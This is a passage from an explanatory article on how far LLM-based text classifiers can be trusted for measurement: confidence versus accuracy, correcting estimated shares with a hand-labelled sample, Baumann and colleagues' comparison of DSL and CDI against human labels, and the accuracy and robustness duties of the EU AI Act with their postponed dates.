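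Using the model's own confidence would take less work, but a model can be confident and still often be wrong. Qwen2.5 3B had an average confidence of 90% on the MedQA questions but answered only 40% correctly. Alkaeed and colleagues also found that models whose answers changed more often didn't consistently show larger changes in confidence. But they compared averages for whole models, so within one model, the less confident answers may still be the ones that change.

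### Correcting the total with a hand-labelled sample

Checking doubtful texts improves individual decisions, but these texts are not typical of the collection. To correct a total, people also need to label a random sample. In the simplest case, where every text has the same chance of selection,

corrected share = classifier's share in the whole collection + (human share − classifier's share) in the sample

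Suppose that a classifier flags 3% of 100,000 comments. In a random sample of 1,000, it flags 30 and people flag 20, because it wrongly flags 11 comments and misses one. Its share in the sample is one percentage point too high, so the corrected share for all the comments is 3% − 1%, or 2%.

| Method | Estimated share | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone, 100,000 comments | 3.0% | ±0.1 points |
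| People alone, 1,000 comments | 2.0% | ±0.9 points |
| Classifier corrected with the sample | 2.0% | ±0.7 points |

The classifier alone gives the most precise figure, but it is the only figure that is biased. Correcting the bias leaves a figure only slightly more precise than the one from human labels alone. Because the label is so rare, the corrected figure would be less precise than the human one if the classifier's labels differed from people's on more than about 2% of the comments.

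Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of using human labels, including two more advanced corrections, Design-based Supervised Learning (DSL) and Confidence-Driven Inference (CDI). DSL also works when some texts are more likely than others to be chosen for human labeling, as long as each text's chance is known and above zero. CDI estimates how much weight to give the model's labels.

Replacing some of the model's labels with human ones hardly helped, since 30% to 38% of the hypotheses with no real difference still produced a false effect. With 100 human labels, CDI reduced this to about 5%, the rate that researchers normally accept, and DSL also reduced it considerably. But both missed real effects much more often than the uncorrected mixture of human and model labels did, by up to 60 percentage points.

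Using only human labels often worked better. With 100 of them, the rate of false effects was about 10%. With 1,000, the overall risk of a wrong conclusion was about 20%, the lowest average of any method. When people can label only a few texts, adding labels from a strong model can still reduce the overall risk, mainly because such a small sample misses many real effects. Using the human labels to pick the best model for each task lowered the risk by about 4 percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o.

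The best choice depends on which mistake would be worse. For claims of a new discovery, Baumann and colleagues recommend human labels alone or CDI. If missing a real effect would be worse, they suggest the uncorrected mixture, even though it produces many false effects.

### What the EU will require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, will require high-risk AI systems, including some classifiers, to be suitably accurate, robust and secure for as long as they are in use. Providers will have to state the level of accuracy in the instructions for use, make the system as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, and take measures against inputs designed to make it fail. A word-substitution search produces such inputs. Ordinary rewording would presumably come under the general duty of robustness, but the article sets no maximum flip rate.

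These duties don't apply yet, because an amending regulation postponed them. The EU published it on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The date for stand-alone high-risk systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. This group includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, so a classifier that sorts job applications would probably be covered, while one that sorts film reviews would not. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.
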